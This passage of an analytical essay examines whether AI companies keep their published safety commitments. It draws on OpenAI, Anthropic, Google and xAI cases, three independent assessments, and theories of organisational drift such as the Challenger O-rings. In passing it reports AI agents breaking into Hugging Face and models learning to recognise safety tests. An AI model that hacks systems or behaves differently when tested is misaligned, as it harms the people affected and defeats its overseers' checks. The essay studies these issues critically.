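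The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the framework's description of the risk. The list of required safeguards beside it has no such condition. OpenAI's defence is not absurd, since a reader could reasonably wonder whether the description limits the requirement. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had taken High cyber capability to be enough to trigger the safeguards ten months before the dispute over this model. Gallagher says in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account from the Midas Project's side, that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler also found the wording clear.

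Even on its own reading of the commitment, OpenAI had to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. OpenAI had treated its uncertainty about the model's hacking ability as a reason to apply safeguards, but it treated inconclusive evidence about autonomy as a reason not to. If it had treated uncertainty about autonomy the same way as uncertainty about hacking, it would probably have needed the safeguards.

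The Midas Project also alleged that OpenAI had violated California's Senate Bill 53, which had taken effect in January. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public ruling appears to have followed. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size.

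After the Hugging Face break-in, Johnston argued that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The models' behaviour doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier. But OpenAI later tested the safeguards that had protected its public products in July, which it had not applied to its own tests, and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in.

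### Anthropic's stronger safeguards in May 2025

Anthropic had promised to apply its ASL-3 protections before releasing a model that might significantly help people trying to make weapons capable of mass casualties. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give such help, so it released the model on 22 May 2025 with the protections active.

This took a lot of staff time and computing. Anthropic's researchers had reported that an early version of the filters against jailbreaks added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model. But the company had spent months preparing them, and there is no public evidence that the launch was delayed.

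Anthropic kept its promise as written on the day it came due, but it had relaxed the security requirement about insiders eight days earlier. Anyone counting successes has to decide whether the older text matters. The older text probably should count for something, although the filters, which Karnofsky credited to the policy, did not depend on the part that Anthropic changed.

### Late documents and a limit on lying

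In the White House pledge of July 2023, Google promised to publish reports on its significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without one. About three weeks later, it published a short model card, which is a summary of a model's abilities and safety tests. Google explained that the first release had been experimental, but millions of people can use an experimental model, and the report is most useful to them before they start.

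A similar dispute arose in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer reasoning. Deep Think's score on a test of abstract reasoning reached 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked Google about these evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson added that Google had also run further tests and that these confirmed the model's safety. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro the following week with a separate model card.

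Gallagher inferred that the public had been using an unannounced new model for seven days, which is plausible but unproven. Google may well have done the tests it described, but the public could not check them, and publishing the results was meant to make that possible.

xAI's case involved less interpretation. A week after publishing its 50% limit on dishonest answers in the MASK test, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objected that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on a computer than when it only talks. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. A result that close to the line invites suspicion, but a company that trained its model to be more honest might get the same score.

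### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new Superalignment team, which would spend four years working on how to control AI much more capable than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

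The promise should have become easier to keep over time, because it covered a fixed amount of computing power and OpenAI kept buying more. But OpenAI never published a schedule, so it could always say that the team would get the computing power later, and nobody could prove a breach before the four years were over. The monitoring that OpenAI adopted in 2026 uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. A failure to monitor is easier to identify, because each training run either has a monitor or does not.

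### What separates the kept promises from the others

| Case | Wording | Who could see that it was due | Cost of keeping it | Recent incident | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, computing pledge, 2023 | No schedule | Nobody | Very high | No | Not kept, according to Fortune's sources |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Fairly clear | Everyone | Low | No | Late |
| Anthropic, ASL-3, 2025 | Fairly clear | Mainly the company | High, but no known delay | No | Kept, after a revision |
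| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1, 2025 | A number | Everyone | Withholding or retraining a model | No | Missed, unless coding models are exempt |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Disputed | Everyone, once OpenAI rated the model | Unknown | No | Disputed |
| Google, Deep Think, 2026 | Open to judgement | Partly the public | Probably low | No | Disputed |
| OpenAI, Astra, 2026 | Clear about halting, not about how long | Mainly the company | Weeks of delay | Yes | Largely kept |

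xAI broke its commitment even though its limit was the most precise of all, but the clear wording did make the failure easier to identify. OpenAI's commitment was less clear, so the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex was mostly about what OpenAI had promised, and much less about whether its safeguards were adequate.

Companies did not always keep the easy promises either. Google's reports were probably the easiest of these promises to keep, while the two that companies kept were demanding. Missing an easy promise can also do a company little harm, since a late document usually leads to a few critical articles. Preparation may matter more than the total burden. Anthropic had its filters ready, and OpenAI needed only a few weeks to finish Astra's safeguards. None of these companies has held back a finished model for many months because of a published promise, so nobody knows what they would do if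 the safeguards were far from ready.

Surprisingly, public triggers seem to go with failure. In both successful cases, the company learned from its own tests that the commitment was due and then told the public. The pattern probably arises because outsiders can see when a company misses a public trigger but may never learn that it ignored a private one. Private triggers will therefore look better in a list like this than they are.

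Astra is the only case that followed a serious incident, and the one in which a company slowed down most visibly. Public attention was also high, so the effect of the incident can't be separated from the effect of the attention. Both would have made it harder for OpenAI to ignore its promise. Outside attention came too late to affect the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, because the Midas Project could object only after OpenAI had published the model's system card.

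Seven cases can't establish which of these factors matters. Five factors, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and most of those combinations have never occurred. OpenAI accounts for three of the cases and Google for two. The complaints about GPT-5.3-Codex, Deep Think and Grok Code Fast 1 all came from the Midas Project, which looks for failures.

The list also leaves out cases where a company tested a model, decided that it fell short of a threshold and carried on. OpenAI made two such decisions about Astra. It concluded that Astra was not Critical in biology, after the model scored below the cut-off on all four current tests, and not High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI described the biology cut-offs as preliminary, and three of the four tests were new. The conclusions may be correct, but Astra scored 0.528 on one test with a cut-off of 0.600, and a slightly lower cut-off might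 have triggered another promise to halt.

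## How large is the gap between promise and practice?

The few cases in the previous section can't show how often companies keep their promises, but three larger assessments apply the same criteria to every company in a sample. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for public evidence that 16 companies did what they promised the US government. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 companies' safety frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) grades nine companies on their safety work as a whole.

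Only the White House study compares promises with practice, and it counts only what companies disclose. Stelling and colleagues assess the promises themselves, so a company can keep every promise and still score badly. The index covers much besides promises, including benchmark results and military contracts.

| Company | White House pledge, end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | Index grade, June 2026 |
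|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| Google, Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| IBM | 53% | – | – |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – |
| Salesforce | 50% | – | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |
| Palantir | 37% or 47% | – | – |
| Adobe, Inflection AI, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each | – | – |
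| Apple | 13% | – | – |
| G42 | – | 24% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | F (0.65) |
| Magic | – | 11% | – |
| Naver | – | 10% | – |
| Z.ai | – | – | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.87) |
| DeepSeek | – | – | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | F (0.33) |

### The White House pledge

Seven companies signed the pledge in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang and colleagues split the pledge's eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from its wording. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. News reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

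The average company earned 53% of the points. The results varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such content and got full marks by default |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described their models' capabilities |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection AI showed that their trust and safety teams had real authority |
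| Sharing information on risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a lasting arrangement with the government |
| Red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk the pledge lists |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company met the standard for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
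| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | Only Anthropic showed that it had a programme to detect insider threats |

Companies did well where disclosure also helps them sell. Every company described what its models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only five met the standard for reporting safety tests, which required the tests to cover severe risks such as help with weapons.

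The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledge suited the early signatories' businesses better. Those companies also tend to publish more about their models, which would raise their scores even if they were no more careful.

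The overall rate falls from 53% to about 50% if we exclude indicators that companies passed by default because the indicators did not apply to them.

### How one indicator became a score

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. In the pledge, companies promised to limit access to weights "to those whose job function requires it". To earn the point, a company had to show that it restricted access to the weights specifically, not just to data or code.

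OpenAI passed because it described an internal service that controls access to sensitive resources, including model weights. Anthropic failed because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned tools for managing access without tying them to weights. Cohere also failed, although it said that only authorised employees who needed access for their role could reach its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools. Google passed on the grounds that only staff with a business need had access. The published explanation for Google's point does not mention weights either, so it is hard to see why Google's statement was enough and Cohere's was not.

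Palantir received all three points for weight security without any evidence, because Wang and colleagues knew of no frontier model that it had developed. The study reports an average for weight security of 23% with these points and 17% without them. The points also explain why it gives Palantir's total as 37% in one place and 47% in another.

A single judgement can also change the top of the ranking. If Anthropic had received the point for limiting access, it would have tied with OpenAI at 83%. Readers can find such problems only because Wang and colleagues published a reason for every score. Most companies provide less explanation for their own claims of compliance.

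Which models the pledge covered is also debatable. The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than any then released. Microsoft signed it, but Microsoft's score is based largely on Phi-4, a small model that the pledge arguably never covered.

### Frameworks measured against other industries

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation specialising in AI risk management, used 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. A company that writes "we may consider" a measure should score lower than one that writes "we will".

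Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores are unsurprising because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice, so it is fairer to compare AI companies with each other. A company that adopted the best provision from any AI company's framework on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Since these provisions already exist, it is hard to argue that they are impossible to write, though a small company might struggle to carry them all out.

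The gap between typical and best practice is greatest in governance, where the median score is 20% and the combined best is 75%. Governance also depends least on unsolved science. A company can appoint a senior risk officer or set up an internal audit without knowing how to control a superhuman model. Yet the median score for having such an officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Reluctance to give anyone the power to delay a launch would explain these omissions better than technical uncertainty does, although some companies may simply not have taken these steps yet.

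No company scored above 50% for its promise to stop if safeguards fell short. OpenAI got 50% because it promised to halt development but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. xAI also got 50%, which seems generous because the scoring rule is supposed to mark down discretionary language and xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification. They said that without change logs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. One of their examples is xAI, which dropped its draft's specific capability thresholds from the final framework it published in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's cyberattack thresholds. The timing looks bad, but the draft applied only to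 future models, so Grok 4 may never have been subject to it.

The scores need updating because Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the pledge to pause, and because Meta and Google DeepMind both published new frameworks in April 2026. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclosed this and published their reasoning for all 780 scores.

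### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. It also sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, and the institute averaged their grades. Each expert graded areas within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator.

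Anthropic came first overall with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic's best grade was a B+ for sharing information. The weakest area was existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company scored above a D+ in that area, and six of the nine failed.

Small differences in grade mean little. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, but the institute calls it a C+ in its text anyway. Suppose five reviewers graded an area. If one had given OpenAI a B instead of a C, its overall score would have risen by about 0.03, enough for a C+.

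The index contains some evidence of conduct that a published framework would not reveal. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The reviewers thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable but lowered the grade because the company had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it.

The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. This is only partly right for OpenAI. Its competitor clause weakened its position, but its promise to halt development remained in force.

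### Public messages and positions on legislation

The Future of Life Institute says that public statements by the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI diverge from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. The institute calls the leaders' messages "reassuring", but that word doesn't fit Demis Hassabis's comparison of the risks of AI to climate change or Elon Musk's warning that it could kill everyone. The evidence for a divergence also varies a good deal between the three companies.

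The evidence of a gap is strongest for OpenAI. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the US Senate to require licences and external audits. The same year OpenAI lobbied European officials to spare general models such as GPT-4 from the strict obligations of the EU's AI Act unless someone adapted them for particular uses. In 2024 it opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, arguing that requirements such as third-party evaluations and incident reports would hinder innovation. At the time, OpenAI's own framework promised that independent third parties would audit its tests. That promise was voluntary, and OpenAI dropped it in 2025. A company may still reasonably prefer a voluntary promise to a rigid law, or a national law to a state one.

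Since then Altman's public position has moved closer to his company's lobbying. In 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. But OpenAI has supported some legislation, including Illinois' Senate Bill 315, which requires independent audits. Its president, Greg Brockman, co-founded Leading the Future, a political fund that has raised over $125 million and opposes what it calls burdensome regulation, including mandatory safety testing before release. OpenAI says it does not directly fund such groups, so Brockman's role is stronger evidence about one powerful executive than about company policy.

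The index is inconsistent about OpenAI's position on California's Senate Bill 53. The evidence sheet given to the reviewers lists OpenAI as having no public stance, while the findings describe it as having opposed the bill. OpenAI had written to Governor Gavin Newsom urging California to align with federal and global rules instead of adding its own. This could be read as opposition, but it is not the same as asking for a veto.

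At Google, the gap is largely between two executives. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called for urgent international action on AI risk, while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. Google itself opposed Senate Bill 1047 and tried to keep general models out of the AI Act's high-risk category. For later bills, the institute relies mainly on trade associations that represent Google. A company may disagree with its trade association, or it may let the association oppose a bill it would be embarrassed to oppose itself.

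xAI's record on legislation offers little evidence against it. Musk publicly supported Senate Bill 1047, and the company has taken no position on most other laws, which shows a lack of engagement rather than lobbying against its founder's views. Reviewers had better grounds for criticising the company's conduct, since they found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

Anthropic's absence from this finding is debatable. It endorsed Senate Bill 53 and the Illinois bill, and gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards, so its lobbying fits its message fairly well. But according to the institute's own evidence sheet, Anthropic's leaders sharpened their warnings as the company weakened its commitments. Mistral has less of a gap between message and conduct. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has described warnings about extreme risks as distraction tactics, and the company has published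 no safety framework, although it promised one at Seoul.

For this indicator, the institute cites news reports, company statements and a trade association's comments on a bill, but no lobbying disclosures. Disclosures would be of limited help because American companies must report which federal bills they lobbied on and how much they spent on lobbying overall, but not which side they took. The amendments a company asked for would be better evidence, but they are often private.

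### Disclosure, silence and the choice of judges

A score of 53% on the White House pledge reflects how much evidence companies published, so it does not show that they kept about half their promises. They promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting. Salesforce, for example, reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises, which may have been excellent, but got no point for them because it had not shown that they covered the required risks.

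Companies can also have good reason to say little about security, since a detailed description of their defences could help a thief. But at least one company met each of the study's indicators on model-weight security without publishing instructions for breaking in, so others could probably disclose more than they do.

Relying on companies' own documents can also make them look better than they are. OpenAI earned the point for advancing safety research because it had developed its Preparedness Framework. Fortune reported that OpenAI had denied its Superalignment team the promised computing power, but this could not affect the score because Wang and colleagues excluded news reports to treat companies equally. Similarly, Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share test results, but their method scores only the promise.

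Companies that publish their weights, such as Mistral, could fairly object that some indicators penalise open models. One indicator in the index concerns preventing users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which a company can hardly do once anyone can download the model. Wang and colleagues gave Meta zero for weight security based on Llama 3.3, whose weights Meta gives away, although the pledge covers only proprietary and unreleased weights. However, the lower scores for open models may partly reflect a real danger, because a company cannot recall a model that people have copied. Mistral also has no safety framework, which openness does not explain.

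The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, and two of the 37 indicators it grades companies on reward engagement with the institute. They cover whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be developed safely. A company might reject that policy for good reasons. Several reviewers also hold strong public views. In a comment the institute published with the grades, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

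There is little sign that supporting the institute improves a company's grade. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, but the company received a D-. The reviewers' shared outlook probably matters more, especially for existential safety, where grades depend heavily on how dangerous the reviewers expect future AI to be. A panel that doubted the danger might have given higher grades for the same evidence, or made the area count for less than a sixth of the total.

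### Where the assessments agree

Of the four developers that appear in all three samples, OpenAI and Anthropic rank in the top two each time. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because all three assessments reward companies for publishing detailed documents, and the index's section on safety frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence. Google DeepMind and Meta swap third and fourth place depending on the measure. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead because it described threats in more detail and used less discretionary language.

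The finding that many promises are too vague to check is more reliable, because anyone can confirm it by reading the promises. Wang and colleagues could not tell from the pledge how much red-teaming was enough, or what "protecting children" required of a company. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks do not define what counts as a "meaningful" increase in danger. The index's reviewers made the same complaint about thresholds in 2026, after several companies had revised their frameworks.

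All three assessments also found little independent checking. Half the companies in the White House study scored zero for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The index's reviewers found that almost no company obtained an independent review of its safety tests, and that developers paid some of the outside testers. Stelling and colleagues looked for a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, and all twelve companies scored zero.

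## How does practice drift while the promise stays on paper?

With so little independent checking, an assessment based on documents can miss a company whose written promise stays the same while its staff do less and less of what the promise describes. Researchers have studied this drift in schools, charities, ferries and spacecraft for about fifty years. Some attribute it to organisations' reasons for writing rules, and others to the effects of pressure on sincere people.

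### Rules adopted for legitimacy

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt formal rules, offices and programmes partly because society expects a respectable organisation to have them, and not only to coordinate work, which is the usual explanation. Conforming brings legitimacy, meaning that others accept the organisation as proper and competent. This helps it get money and survive, whether or not the rules improve the work.

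The rules are too general for particular jobs and often conflict with one another. An organisation could refuse to adopt them or admit that they don't work, but it would lose support. Instead it keeps the rules and lets staff get the job done in other ways. It also avoids measuring results, since measurements would expose the difference between the rules and the work. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates.

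Such an organisation depends on an assumption of good faith. Managers assume that staff are doing their jobs properly, outsiders assume the same of the managers, and inspections become ceremonial because a thorough one would imply distrust. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud, and thought that committed staff often work hard behind the scenes to make things run well.

Their account applies best where results are hard to judge. A buyer can inspect a car, but it is harder to tell how much a school has taught its pupils, and harder still to tell whether a safety team has prevented a catastrophe. Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks in just over two years, which fits their account. But companies would also copy a format that worked, so the spread doesn't show that the frameworks exist for appearances.

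### Following a policy that doesn't work

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, thought researchers had focused too much on organisations that ignore their own policies. They considered another kind of decoupling more common and more consequential, in which staff carry out a policy that does not achieve its purpose. Organisations that try to monitor activities with unclear effects become more complicated, reform themselves continually and often divert resources from their main goals.

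*Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) found both kinds in a random sample of 200 charities around San Francisco. Ninety-three had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some never put the plan into practice, while others followed it even though it had little clear connection to the charity's goals.

More inspection can close the first gap but may not affect the second. Nestlé, for instance, made a serious effort to monitor and remedy child labour among its cocoa suppliers, but years later had not substantially reduced it. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) compared four multinationals and found that two had largely avoided this problem. Those two investigated what was happening at each site and adapted their methods, while the other two concentrated on applying the same methods everywhere.

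The finding comes from only four companies, but it suggests a trade-off for AI. An auditor can easily check whether a company ran a fixed list of tests, but those tests will reveal little if models learn to recognise them. A company that keeps changing its tests may learn more about its models but be harder to audit.

Neither gap proves that anyone intended to deceive. *Faking it or muddling through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews to study 17 multinationals, and found that practice diverged from policy in different ways and for different reasons even among companies under identical pressure. Where parts of a company responded without central coordination, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned.

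### How NASA came to accept damage

Normalisation of deviance is the process by which people in an organisation come to treat departures from their own standards as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. Neither NASA nor Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident shows how that standard changed:

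1. In 1977 a test showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted that it would close. A NASA engineer called it unacceptable to leave the design unchanged, but Thiokol expected no significant problems.
2. In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a ring. Nobody reported this at the top-level review before the next flight.
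3. In December 1982 NASA accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup. Its rules required shuttle systems to survive a single failure, so in March 1983 an official signed a waiver, days before the next launch.
4. In February 1984 gas damaged two rings on one flight. Engineers calculated that it could burn no deeper than 0.090 inches, and a ring with simulated damage of 0.095 inches had still sealed in the laboratory. NASA now approved flights on which it expected some damage.
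5. In July 1985, after a backup ring had also suffered damage, NASA put a formal constraint on launches, according to the Presidential Commission. Managers waived it, and the shuttle flew six more times.
6. On 28 January 1986 NASA launched Challenger with the joints at about 31°F. The coldest earlier flight had been at 53°F.

After each warning, NASA reviewed the evidence, accepted the risk and launched again. Reviewers compared new damage with the damage they had accepted last time, so the standard moved from no contact with hot gas to a margin of 0.005 inches without anyone deciding to lower it that far. Engineers warned about the cold before Challenger's last flight, but Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* notes that they lacked the data to persuade managers.

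Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why competent people behaved this way. The warnings were mixed, because after a bad flight the next one often had less damage or none, suggesting that the latest fix had worked. Some warnings seemed to come from freak circumstances, and others became so frequent that engineers took them as a sign that the machine was working as predicted. NASA stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but its schedule and budget left no time or money to study ambiguous ones thoroughly.

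The O-rings also show how a safety procedure can defeat its own purpose. NASA checked each joint by forcing air between the rings. During the first nine flights, mostly at lower test pressures, it found only one damaged ring in the joints between segments. After it raised the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, over half the missions had damage or leaks in those joints. Engineers concluded that the test air was blowing holes in the putty that shielded the rings. The check was probably making the joints more dangerous, even though staff were carrying it out properly.

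Normalisation is easy to see in a case that ended in disaster, but organisations revise their standards all the time, and an early standard may really be too strict. A revision deserves more trust if it rests on understanding what caused the problem than if it rests mainly on the fact that nothing has gone wrong yet. When Challenger launched, engineers at NASA still disagreed about how far the joint opened, and the tests meant to settle the question were unfinished.

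### Small savings and layered defences

Practice can also drift when there are no warnings to explain away. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described work as taking place within three limits, beyond which the company fails financially, its staff have more work than they can bear, or the work becomes unsafe. People constantly vary how they work. Because managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, the variations that last tend to be cheaper and easier, and over time the work moves towards the limit of safety.

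Layers of protection can hide this drift, because nothing visible happens when one layer weakens. Suppose a company has three independent safeguards, each of which misses 10% of dangerous requests, so all three miss the same request 0.1% of the time. If three teams each save money by letting their safeguard's miss rate rise to 20%, each team sees only that its own rate has doubled, but dangerous requests now get through 0.8% of the time, eight times as often as before.

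Rasmussen found a similar pattern in the events that led a ferry to capsize off Zeebrugge in 1987. People responsible for cargo, passengers, timetables and docking each tried to run their part efficiently, and none of them could see how their decisions combined. He thought punishing whoever made the last mistake would achieve little, since another ordinary mistake would have set off the accident later.

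He also had doubts about wider safety margins, because people tend to use them up, and about safety campaigns, which work only while the pressure continues. He preferred to make the edge visible and let people practise working near it. That is difficult in AI, because nobody knows exactly where the edge is. A threshold in a safety framework is an attempt to mark the edge, but it helps only if the company tests thoroughly enough to notice when a model reaches it.

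### Shorter tests on earlier versions

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave people to test its models. Testers had six months with GPT-4 but days with o3, then its newest reasoning model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the work. One tester called the change reckless and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. All three articles repeat the same investigation, so they do not confirm one another.

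OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The number of days spent testing can't show whether he is right, because a computer may do in an afternoon what used to take people weeks. But experts still need time to think of new ways to misuse a model. Better measures would be the hours of expert work per model and the number of serious problems discovered only after release.

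It is easier to establish that OpenAI was under pressure than that the quality of its testing fell. Sources told the newspaper that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, which is the push for efficiency that Rasmussen described. The process Vaughan described could then follow, since each time a company releases a model after a few days of testing and no visible disaster results, a few days comes to seem normal. OpenAI's conduct with Astra shows that a company can also reverse direction, though OpenAI did so only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

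Testers had also sometimes worked on checkpoints, which are versions saved before the company had finished changing the model. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may usually have been true, but further training is meant to change a model, so a company could repeat a sample of the tests on the final version and publish any differences.

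OpenAI had also committed to testing whether extra training could make its models more useful for purposes such as developing biological weapons. These tests need special data and outside experts. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini included a result for a specially trained GPT-4o and none for newer models.

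That same month OpenAI revised its framework, and Adler complained that the new version no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. If both accounts are right, OpenAI was already falling short of its promise before it weakened the text. Outsiders who compare only the two versions of the framework would date the change in practice too late.

### Advice without a veto, and repeated exceptions

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the leadership makes the decisions. NASA's experience suggests that the quality of information may matter as much as the power to say no. Senior managers there knew about the O-rings but relied on the project's own engineers to tell them how serious the problem was. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because the organisation's structure hides how serious a danger is even when nobody conceals anything.

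NASA's internal safety office depended on the agency for money and authority and could not run its own tests. An outside panel was independent but inspected too rarely. After the Challenger accident, the Presidential Commission called for a safety office with independent funding and direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office without that authority, and safety staff at NASA's centres still got their funding from the activities they supervised. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of treating damage from falling foam as acceptable.

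An advisory group without a veto can still be influential, but it is hard to interpret a record of leaders always following its advice, because advisers may stop raising objections they expect leaders to reject. Advisers may also feel pressure, as Karnofsky did at Anthropic, to find that a model falls below a threshold. An adviser who keeps losing arguments can resign, as Leike did in 2024, but then the company has one fewer person likely to object. A record of each recommendation, written before leaders decide, would be more informative than a count of how often advisers and leaders agreed.

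Practice can also change through exceptions while the text stays the same. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and xAI exempted a model designed for coding. Each company had a reason specific to the case, and none was absurd, but together the cases show how easily a company can find a category of model that its promise doesn't cover. Exceptions become routine when staff cite the previous one instead of arguing for the new one. Three cases at three companies don't establish that this has happened. If every exception had an expiry date, someone would have to argue for it again.

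### When capability passes for safety

Safety-washing can happen even as a company does more and more work under the name of safety, if that work mainly makes its models more capable. Ren and colleagues measured how easily benchmarks allow this. They gave 26 chat models twelve tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation and gave each model a single capability score.

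Finally, they compared the models' order on capability with their order on each safety benchmark. The result, called a Spearman correlation, is 100% if the two orders match and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

| What a high safety score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
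|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answering hard science questions (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Showing little bias in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Stating confidence accurately | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
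| Resisting jailbreaks | Three types of attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Behaving ethically in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

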